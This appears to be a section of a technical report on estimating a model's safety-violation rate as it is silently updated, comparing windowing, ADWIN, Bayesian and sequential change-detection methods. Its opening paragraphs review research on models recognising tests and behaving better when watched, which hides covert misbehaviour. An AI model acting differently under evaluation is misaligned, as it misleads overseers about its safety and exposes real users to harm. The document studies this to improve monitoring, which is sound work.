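*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records of model behaviour as tests or real use. If one record of each kind is chosen at random, the models rate the test as more test-like 76–89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newer models did better than its older ones. Because the models were asked to make this judgement, the results don't show whether they make it unprompted or change their behaviour as a result.

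*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models can recognise tests and that this can change their behaviour. Anthropic found signs in a model's internal activity that it recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions, but in under 1% of real conversations. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

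Vishwarupe and colleagues also prove that an average score can't reveal such a gap. One model might always break the policy in test-like settings and never in realistic ones, while another breaks it half the time in both. A test that mixes the two settings equally gives both models a score of 50%.

No choice of window can correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the model breaks the policy in 1% of responses when it recognises a test and 5% when it doesn't. If it recognises 25% of test prompts, the measured rate is 4%. An update that raises recognition to 75% lowers the measured rate to 2%. The procedure would correctly detect the change, discard the old data and estimate that violations had halved, but the rate would still be 5% for users whose prompts the model never mistakes for tests.

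One check is to compare how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for a new model and finds similar rates, except on a jailbreak test, but cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

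More realistic tests can narrow the gap. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares the UK AI Security Institute's tests with records of its staff using Claude Code for real work. The comparison helps separate two kinds of clues that a model is being tested: those in the test environment, which a tester can remove, and those in the task itself. The institute notes that clues in the task may be unavoidable, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use.

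## How does it compare with other ways of choosing the data?

The local change-point procedure has several alternatives, some of them much simpler. This section compares the methods on the same 60-day record, in which the violation rate rose from 2% to 4% ten days ago. All estimates for this record are calculated from expected counts, not taken from published results.

### Fixed windows and declining weights

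The simplest rule always averages the same number of days. A 7-day window gives an estimate of 4.00%, with a standard error of 0.52 percentage points. A 30-day window gives 2.67%, because two-thirds of its data come from the old model.

The 7-day window works here only because the update happened more than a week ago. After any change, however small, all the old data leave the window within seven days, so they can't bias the estimate for longer than that. But the estimate never becomes more precise. If the rate had stayed at 2% for all 60 days, the 7-day window's standard error would be 0.37 points, about twice that of the 32-day window that the local change-point procedure would keep.

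A smoother version gives every day some weight, but less to older days. If pⱼ is the violation rate measured j days ago, the estimate is

Σ λʲpⱼ / Σ λʲ

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.794, the weights halve every three days and the estimate is 3.80%. With λ = 0.906, they halve every seven days and the estimate is 3.26%. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, call methods of this kind "passive", because they adapt continuously without ever deciding whether something has changed.

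Both simple rules beat the local change-point procedure in the first few days after an update. Three days after the rate doubles, the procedure still estimates 2.19%, while the 7-day window gives 2.86% and the weighted average with a three-day half-life gives 3.00%. The tradeoff is that the procedure is more precise when the model is stable but reacts later to changes. A tester who mainly fears missing a rise could reasonably report a 7-day average beside the longer one.

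### ADWIN

Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà proposed ADWIN (short for "adaptive windowing") in 2007 for streaming data. Khan and Sadaoui include it among 15 methods for detecting when a classifier starts making more mistakes. Like a policy violation, a mistake either happens or doesn't, so ADWIN can be applied directly to policy violations.

ADWIN keeps a window of recent data and considers many ways of splitting it into an older part and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold ε, it drops the oldest data and checks again. The version meant for practical use sets

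ε = √(2σ² ln(2/δ′)/m) + 2 ln(2/δ′)/(3m), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of responses in the two parts, σ² is the variance of the outcomes in the window, and δ′ is a chosen error level δ divided by the logarithm of the window's size.

With δ = 0.05, ADWIN's threshold for a split at the update is 1.5 points when the window covers all 60 days. The averages before and after the update differ by 2 points, so ADWIN starts dropping old data. But as the older part shrinks, its average becomes noisier and the threshold rises. Dropping one day at a time, ADWIN stops with 23 days left, because the threshold has just passed 2 points. More than half of the remaining data come from the old model, and the estimate is 2.87%. Ten days later, ADWIN would still keep nine days of old data and estimate 3.4%.

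The local change-point procedure avoids this by starting its window from the most recent data and extending it backwards, whereas ADWIN starts with the long window and removes only as much as it must. A more cautious version of ADWIN, which has the full mathematical guarantee, has a threshold of 6.4 points for this record and would keep all the data, as Han and colleagues' method did under its most cautious settings.

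### Averaging over possible dates

A tester can average over many windows instead of choosing one. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate a probability for every possible run length, which is the time since the last change. The final estimate is the average of the estimates for each run length, weighted by those probabilities.

Each day, the method multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability of that day's result, as predicted from the data since the supposed change. It then splits the product into two parts. A share H goes to a run length of zero, in case a change has just occurred, and the rest goes to a run length one day longer. If changes are equally likely on any day and occur every λ days on average, H is 1/λ.

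This method requires two assumptions that the others don't. The first is how often changes occur. For the running example, a natural choice is 0.86 changes a year, the average that Chauvin and colleagues found across 189 endpoints. The second is a prior distribution for the violation rate after a change. The calculation here uses a prior with the same weight as 50 responses, one of them a violation.

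Ten days after the update, the method assigns about 54% probability to a run length of exactly ten days, 83% to nine to eleven days, and under 1% to no change in the whole record. The resulting estimate is 3.85%, which is slightly low because some of the probability is on longer runs that include data from the old model.

The Bayesian estimate also moves more gradually. The local change-point procedure reports 2.25% on the fourth day after the update and 4.00% on the fifth. On the fifth day, the Bayesian method gives a probability of about 40% to a recent change and reports about 2.8%. That estimate depends heavily on how often the tester assumes changes happen, and assuming one every six weeks would raise it to about 3.5%. By the tenth day, there is enough data that the assumption has little effect.

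Adams and MacKay tried their method on three datasets, one of which was close to Spokoiny's problem. They modelled daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975 as normal noise whose variance stays constant between changes, and assumed a change every 250 days on average. They plotted the results beside events such as the start of the 1973 oil embargo, but didn't compare the method's forecasts with those of other methods.

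The next table compares the methods. For ADWIN and the local change-point procedure, the error is calculated as if the tester had fixed the selected window in advance. Calculating the error of the Bayesian estimate would require a simulation.

| Method | Data used | Estimate | Root-mean-square error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 7 days | 4.00% | 0.52 |
| Fixed window | 30 days | 2.67% | 1.35 |
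| Declining weights | Weight halves every 3 days | 3.80% | 0.51 |
| Declining weights | Weight halves every 7 days | 3.26% | 0.80 |
| ADWIN | 23 days | 2.87% | 1.16 |
| Bayesian averaging | All run lengths | 3.85% | – |
| Local change-point procedure | 8 days | 4.00% | 0.49 |

A well-chosen fixed window or half-life gives nearly the same error as the adaptive procedure on this record, but the tester would have to choose it without knowing when the update happened.

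### When old data are worth keeping

Including some data from before the update can improve the estimate, although the comparison so far has treated such data as contamination. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that when the relationship between the variables in a regression has changed once, the trade-off between bias and noise often favours including some older data in the forecast. Older data help most when the change is small, when there are few observations since the change, and when the older data are less noisy than the new.

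For a violation rate, the calculation is simple. Suppose there are a responses from after the update and b from before it, the rate changed by Δ, and the variance of a single outcome is about v in both periods. Adding all the old data reduces the expected squared error if

Δ² < v × (1/a + 1/b)

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the difference between the two averages, so the old data are worth adding whenever the true change is smaller than that standard error. With 2,000 new responses and 10,000 old ones, the limit is 0.34 percentage points at a rate of 2%. Allowing for the higher variance at the new rate raises it to about 0.38.

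The tester could also add only some of the old data. The table shows the best amount for different updates that happened ten days ago.

| Change in rate | Old data worth adding | Error without old data (points) | Error with the best amount (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 2.1% | All 50 days | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 2% to 2.3% | 15 days | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 2% to 2.5% | 3.6 days | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 2% to 3% | 1 day | 0.38 | 0.37 |
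| 2% to 4% | About 70 responses | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The longest window without a change is therefore never quite the most accurate one here, although the difference is negligible when the rate doubles. Old data are slightly more useful after a rise than after a fall, because yes-or-no outcomes vary less at lower rates. This fits Pesaran and Timmermann's third condition.

This result is hard to use because the best amount of old data depends on the date and size of the change. Pesaran and Timmermann tested a method that estimates both and then calculates how much to include. In 5,000 simulated runs of each experiment, it generally did slightly worse than using only the data since the estimated change. The estimated dates were often wrong. For example, when a large change occurred at observation 75 of 100, the average estimate was 62.

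They therefore also tried methods that don't estimate the change. One is a plain average of the forecasts from many window lengths. This worked particularly well for small changes, while methods that first tested for a change did best with large ones. Averaging does badly on the running example, where the change is large. The average of the estimates from all windows of 6 to 60 days is 2.82%. *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window* instead uses CUSUM tests in reverse order to find the window with the smallest forecast error.

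The local change-point procedure incidentally gets part of this benefit, because it keeps old data when it fails to detect a change, and it tends to miss small changes. But its threshold is well above the point where old data stop being useful. In the running example, old data become harmful at a change of about 0.38 points, while T typically reaches 5 only when the rate has risen by about a full point. Between those two sizes, the procedure tends to keep data that make the estimate worse.

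### Checking every day

In the running example, a critical value of 5 limits the chance of a false alarm to about 5% on any one day. For a tester who recomputes the window every morning, that allows up to 18 days with a false alarm each year, even if the model never changes.

False alarms are tolerable for the estimate itself. Each one shortens the window for that day, but the next day's calculation starts afresh and may restore it. The propagation condition limits the average loss on each day separately. False alarms are a bigger problem when the tester waits for the first rejection and then acts on it, for example by announcing that the provider has changed the model. A tester who keeps checking for long enough is almost certain to make a false announcement. Li found this problem with a standard test repeated after every new score. In one experiment, 16 of the test's 60 detections came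 before the change had happened.

Sequential methods set their thresholds for continuous checking. Many of them, including CUSUM, control the average time to a false alarm. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write the CUSUM statistic as

Mₙ = (likelihood ratio of response n) × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

Suppose CUSUM is set to detect a rise from 2% to 4%. Each violation doubles M, and each harmless response reduces it by about 2%. At the old rate, an average day's results cut M to less than a third, so it keeps returning to around 1. At the new rate, M grows almost fivefold a day. Setting the alarm threshold at 73,000 guarantees an average of at least 73,000 responses, or one year, between false alarms. After the rise, M takes about seven days to reach that threshold. The local change-point procedure detects the rise in only about five days, but it allows many more false alarms.

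Shin and colleagues' e-detectors require the tester to specify only a range of acceptable behaviour, such as an average rate of at most 2%, rather than both rates in advance. An e-detector adds up many running bets against the claim that nothing has changed, with a new bet starting at each observation. The limit on false alarms holds for any bounded scores, even if they are dependent or their distribution is unknown. As an example, Shin and colleagues applied a detector to the Cleveland Cavaliers' points margins, with the average time between false alarms set to at least 1,000 games. It detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

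Another approach uses confidence sequences. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one look at the data. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, however often the tester looks. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) reports that these intervals can be less than twice as wide as ordinary ones. In the running example, an interval of plus or minus 0.9 points from ten days of data would widen to at most plus or minus 1.8.

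A confidence sequence assumes that the true value stays the same, so it doesn't protect against stale data by itself. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, use that assumption to test for change. They build one sequence forwards from the start of the record and another backwards from today. If no value lies in both, they infer that the true value has changed. Like the growing windows of the local change-point procedure, the backward sequence starts today and extends into the past.

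Running confidence sequences backwards in time generally works only for independent observations. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, therefore use forward sequences instead and start a new one at every observation. They declare a change when the sequences have no value in common. If each sequence has an error probability of α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α observations. They also describe a stricter version that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but it usually takes longer to detect a change the longer the model has been stable.

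These methods detect whether the model has changed, and a tester can use them alongside a window. The tester uses the sequential alarm to decide when to tell other people about a change, and the window to estimate the model's current safety. Holding the window procedure to the alarm's stricter standard would keep old data in the average for longer.

### Acting on an outside signal

A fingerprint of the model's outputs can reveal an update long before enough violations have accumulated to show it. Hourly checks would also be cheap, at an average of $0.52 a year for each endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues monitored through text alone. By contrast, an earlier project that ran a standard benchmark daily on five services stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

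The signal gives the tester a date, so the tester doesn't have to search for one. But the fingerprint also reacts to changes that don't affect safety, so the tester has to choose among at least three ways of handling the older data.

The first alternative is to discard all data from before the signal. This is the safest way to avoid missing a rise, and it matches Xie's advice that after an alarm, guarantees based on earlier data may have to be suspended and rebuilt. But the estimate then depends on very little data for several days, and a harmless hardware change reduces its precision as much as a new model does.

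Another option is to test whether the violation rate changed at that date. Because there is only one date to test, the tester can use a critical value of 1.92 instead of 5 and still limit false alarms to about 5%. If the rate doubles from 2%, the test statistic then takes about 240 responses to reach the critical value, instead of 630.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024) developed a sequential test for this purpose in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. It compares the scores of a baseline model and the current model on the same prompts, and users can set a tolerance so that it ignores small changes. The researchers used fine-tuning (further training on selected data) to remove the safety training from three open-weight models and saved ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the least altered versions of one model almost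 80% of the time and raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. A tester can't query the old model after a silent update, but could use scores saved before the update.

*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of prompts and a fresh one. On the fixed set, it measures the share of prompts whose outcome changed, for example from an answer to a refusal. This can reveal changes that cancel out in the average. The share doesn't show whether the changes were improvements, so someone still has to inspect the affected prompts.

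Any such test can miss a real change. One day after the rate doubles, the test at a known date detects it only about 40% of the time. In the other cases, the tester would keep 50 days of misleading data. A more careful tester would keep the old data only after ruling out a rise large enough to matter. If the rate is still 2%, the tester needs roughly 1,200 new responses, or six days of testing, for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of one percentage point.

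The remaining response keeps the old data at a reduced weight. Suppose the tester expects updates to move the rate by about s points in either direction. The old average is then a noisy measurement of the new rate, with an extra variance of s². If A is the variance of the new average and B that of the old one, the best weight for the old average is

A/(A + B + s²)

With s = 1 point and a rate near 2%, the old average gets a weight of 49% one day after the signal and 9% after ten days. The table compares the resulting errors in percentage points. "Keep everything" applies when a test finds no change.

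| Response | 1 day later, rate doubled | 1 day later, rate unchanged | 10 days later, rate doubled | 10 days later, rate unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard older data | 1.39 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Keep everything | 1.97 | 0.14 | 1.67 | 0.13 |
| Reduce the weight | 1.21 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

On the first day, reducing the weight of the old data gives a smaller error than discarding it in both cases, even though the doubling is twice as large as the tester expected. However, the reduced-weight estimate averages 3.0% when the true rate is 4%, so its errors are mostly too low and make the model look safer than it is. Discarding the old data gives a noisier but unbiased estimate. By the tenth day, the choice hardly matters.

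The weight can also come from the data. *Locally adaptive estimation methods with application to univariate time series* (Elagin, 2008) describes stagewise aggregation, which can be used on yes-or-no data. It starts with the shortest window and blends in each longer one, giving it less weight the more its average disagrees with the estimate so far. The procedure stops when the disagreement reaches a critical value. Suppose the weight falls in a straight line from 1 at perfect agreement to 0 at a critical value of 5. In the running example, the estimate is 4% after the 8-day window. The 16-day window then gets a weight of one half and the 32-day window gets none, so the final estimate is 3.6%.

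A fingerprint can miss some changes, so the date of the last signal is best used as the earliest possible start of the window, and the local change-point procedure should still search for changes after that date.

### Testing today's model again

The methods in this family were designed for data like daily currency returns, where an analyst gets one observation per day and can't collect more. A tester with access to an endpoint is usually better off, because the model will answer as many prompts today as the tester is willing to pay for.

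Suppose the tester sends 2,000 fresh prompts today. If the true violation rate is 4%, the result is as precise as the estimate from the ideal ten-day window, with a 95% interval from about 3.1% to 4.9%. If the rate is 2%, the interval runs from about 1.4% to 2.6%. If none of the 2,000 responses breaks the policy, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.15%.

The test can cost very little. At the prices in Li's study, grading 2,000 responses costs $3.12 with the stronger of two automated graders and $0.39 with the cheaper one. If prompts average 100 tokens and responses 500, generating the responses costs about $1.30 at the average prices of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored. Those endpoints were among the cheapest available, but even if generating the responses cost 20 times as much, the whole test would cost about $30.

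Fresh batches can also replace daily testing without increasing the number of prompts. The tester in the running example sends 200 prompts a day, or 2,000 every ten days. If the tester instead sent all 2,000 on every tenth day, a single comparison between the next batch and a long record at the old rate would detect a doubling of that rate about 99% of the time. The average delay would be five days, similar to that of the local change-point procedure, and each batch would have a valid confidence interval. But the tester would get no new information between batches and could miss a fault that lasted three days.

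If server conditions vary, the rate in a batch from one day may not match the rate over the following week. Each batch also requires 2,000 prompts the model hasn't seen, and writing that many difficult and varied attacks is much harder than paying for the responses.

The required batch grows quickly as violations become rarer, but it can remain affordable. At the 0.0466% rate OpenAI estimated for harassment, 2,000 responses would contain about one violation. Measuring the rate to within a quarter of its value would take about 132,000 responses, which would cost about $290 to generate and grade at the same prices. With a batch that large, grader errors are likely to be the bigger problem, because a grader that wrongly flags even 0.1% of harmless responses would triple the measured rate.

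Some safety data can't be collected on demand, and incident counts are the clearest example. If a provider or regulator records how often real users report serious harm, the number of reports depends on how many people used the model and what they asked it. An analyst can't request another 2,000 incidents from today, so they need a window of past data, as the currency analyst does.

When people label the traffic, a provider can draw a new sample from today's conversations, but at one minute each, 2,000 labels take about 33 hours. Last month's labels already exist, so it makes sense to use as many of them as still apply. An outside tester can't see the traffic and may have to rely on the labels the provider publishes.

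Long agent tasks, in which a model works with software tools for minutes or hours, can be too expensive to repeat. If one run costs $20, a batch of 2,000 costs $40,000, and a tester may be able to afford only ten runs a day. A ten-day window then holds 100 runs, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points at a 4% violation rate. Old results are most valuable when new runs are this scarce, but the window procedure also has the least power to detect whether they still apply. It would take at least 63 days to detect a doubling of the violation rate from 2% to 4%.
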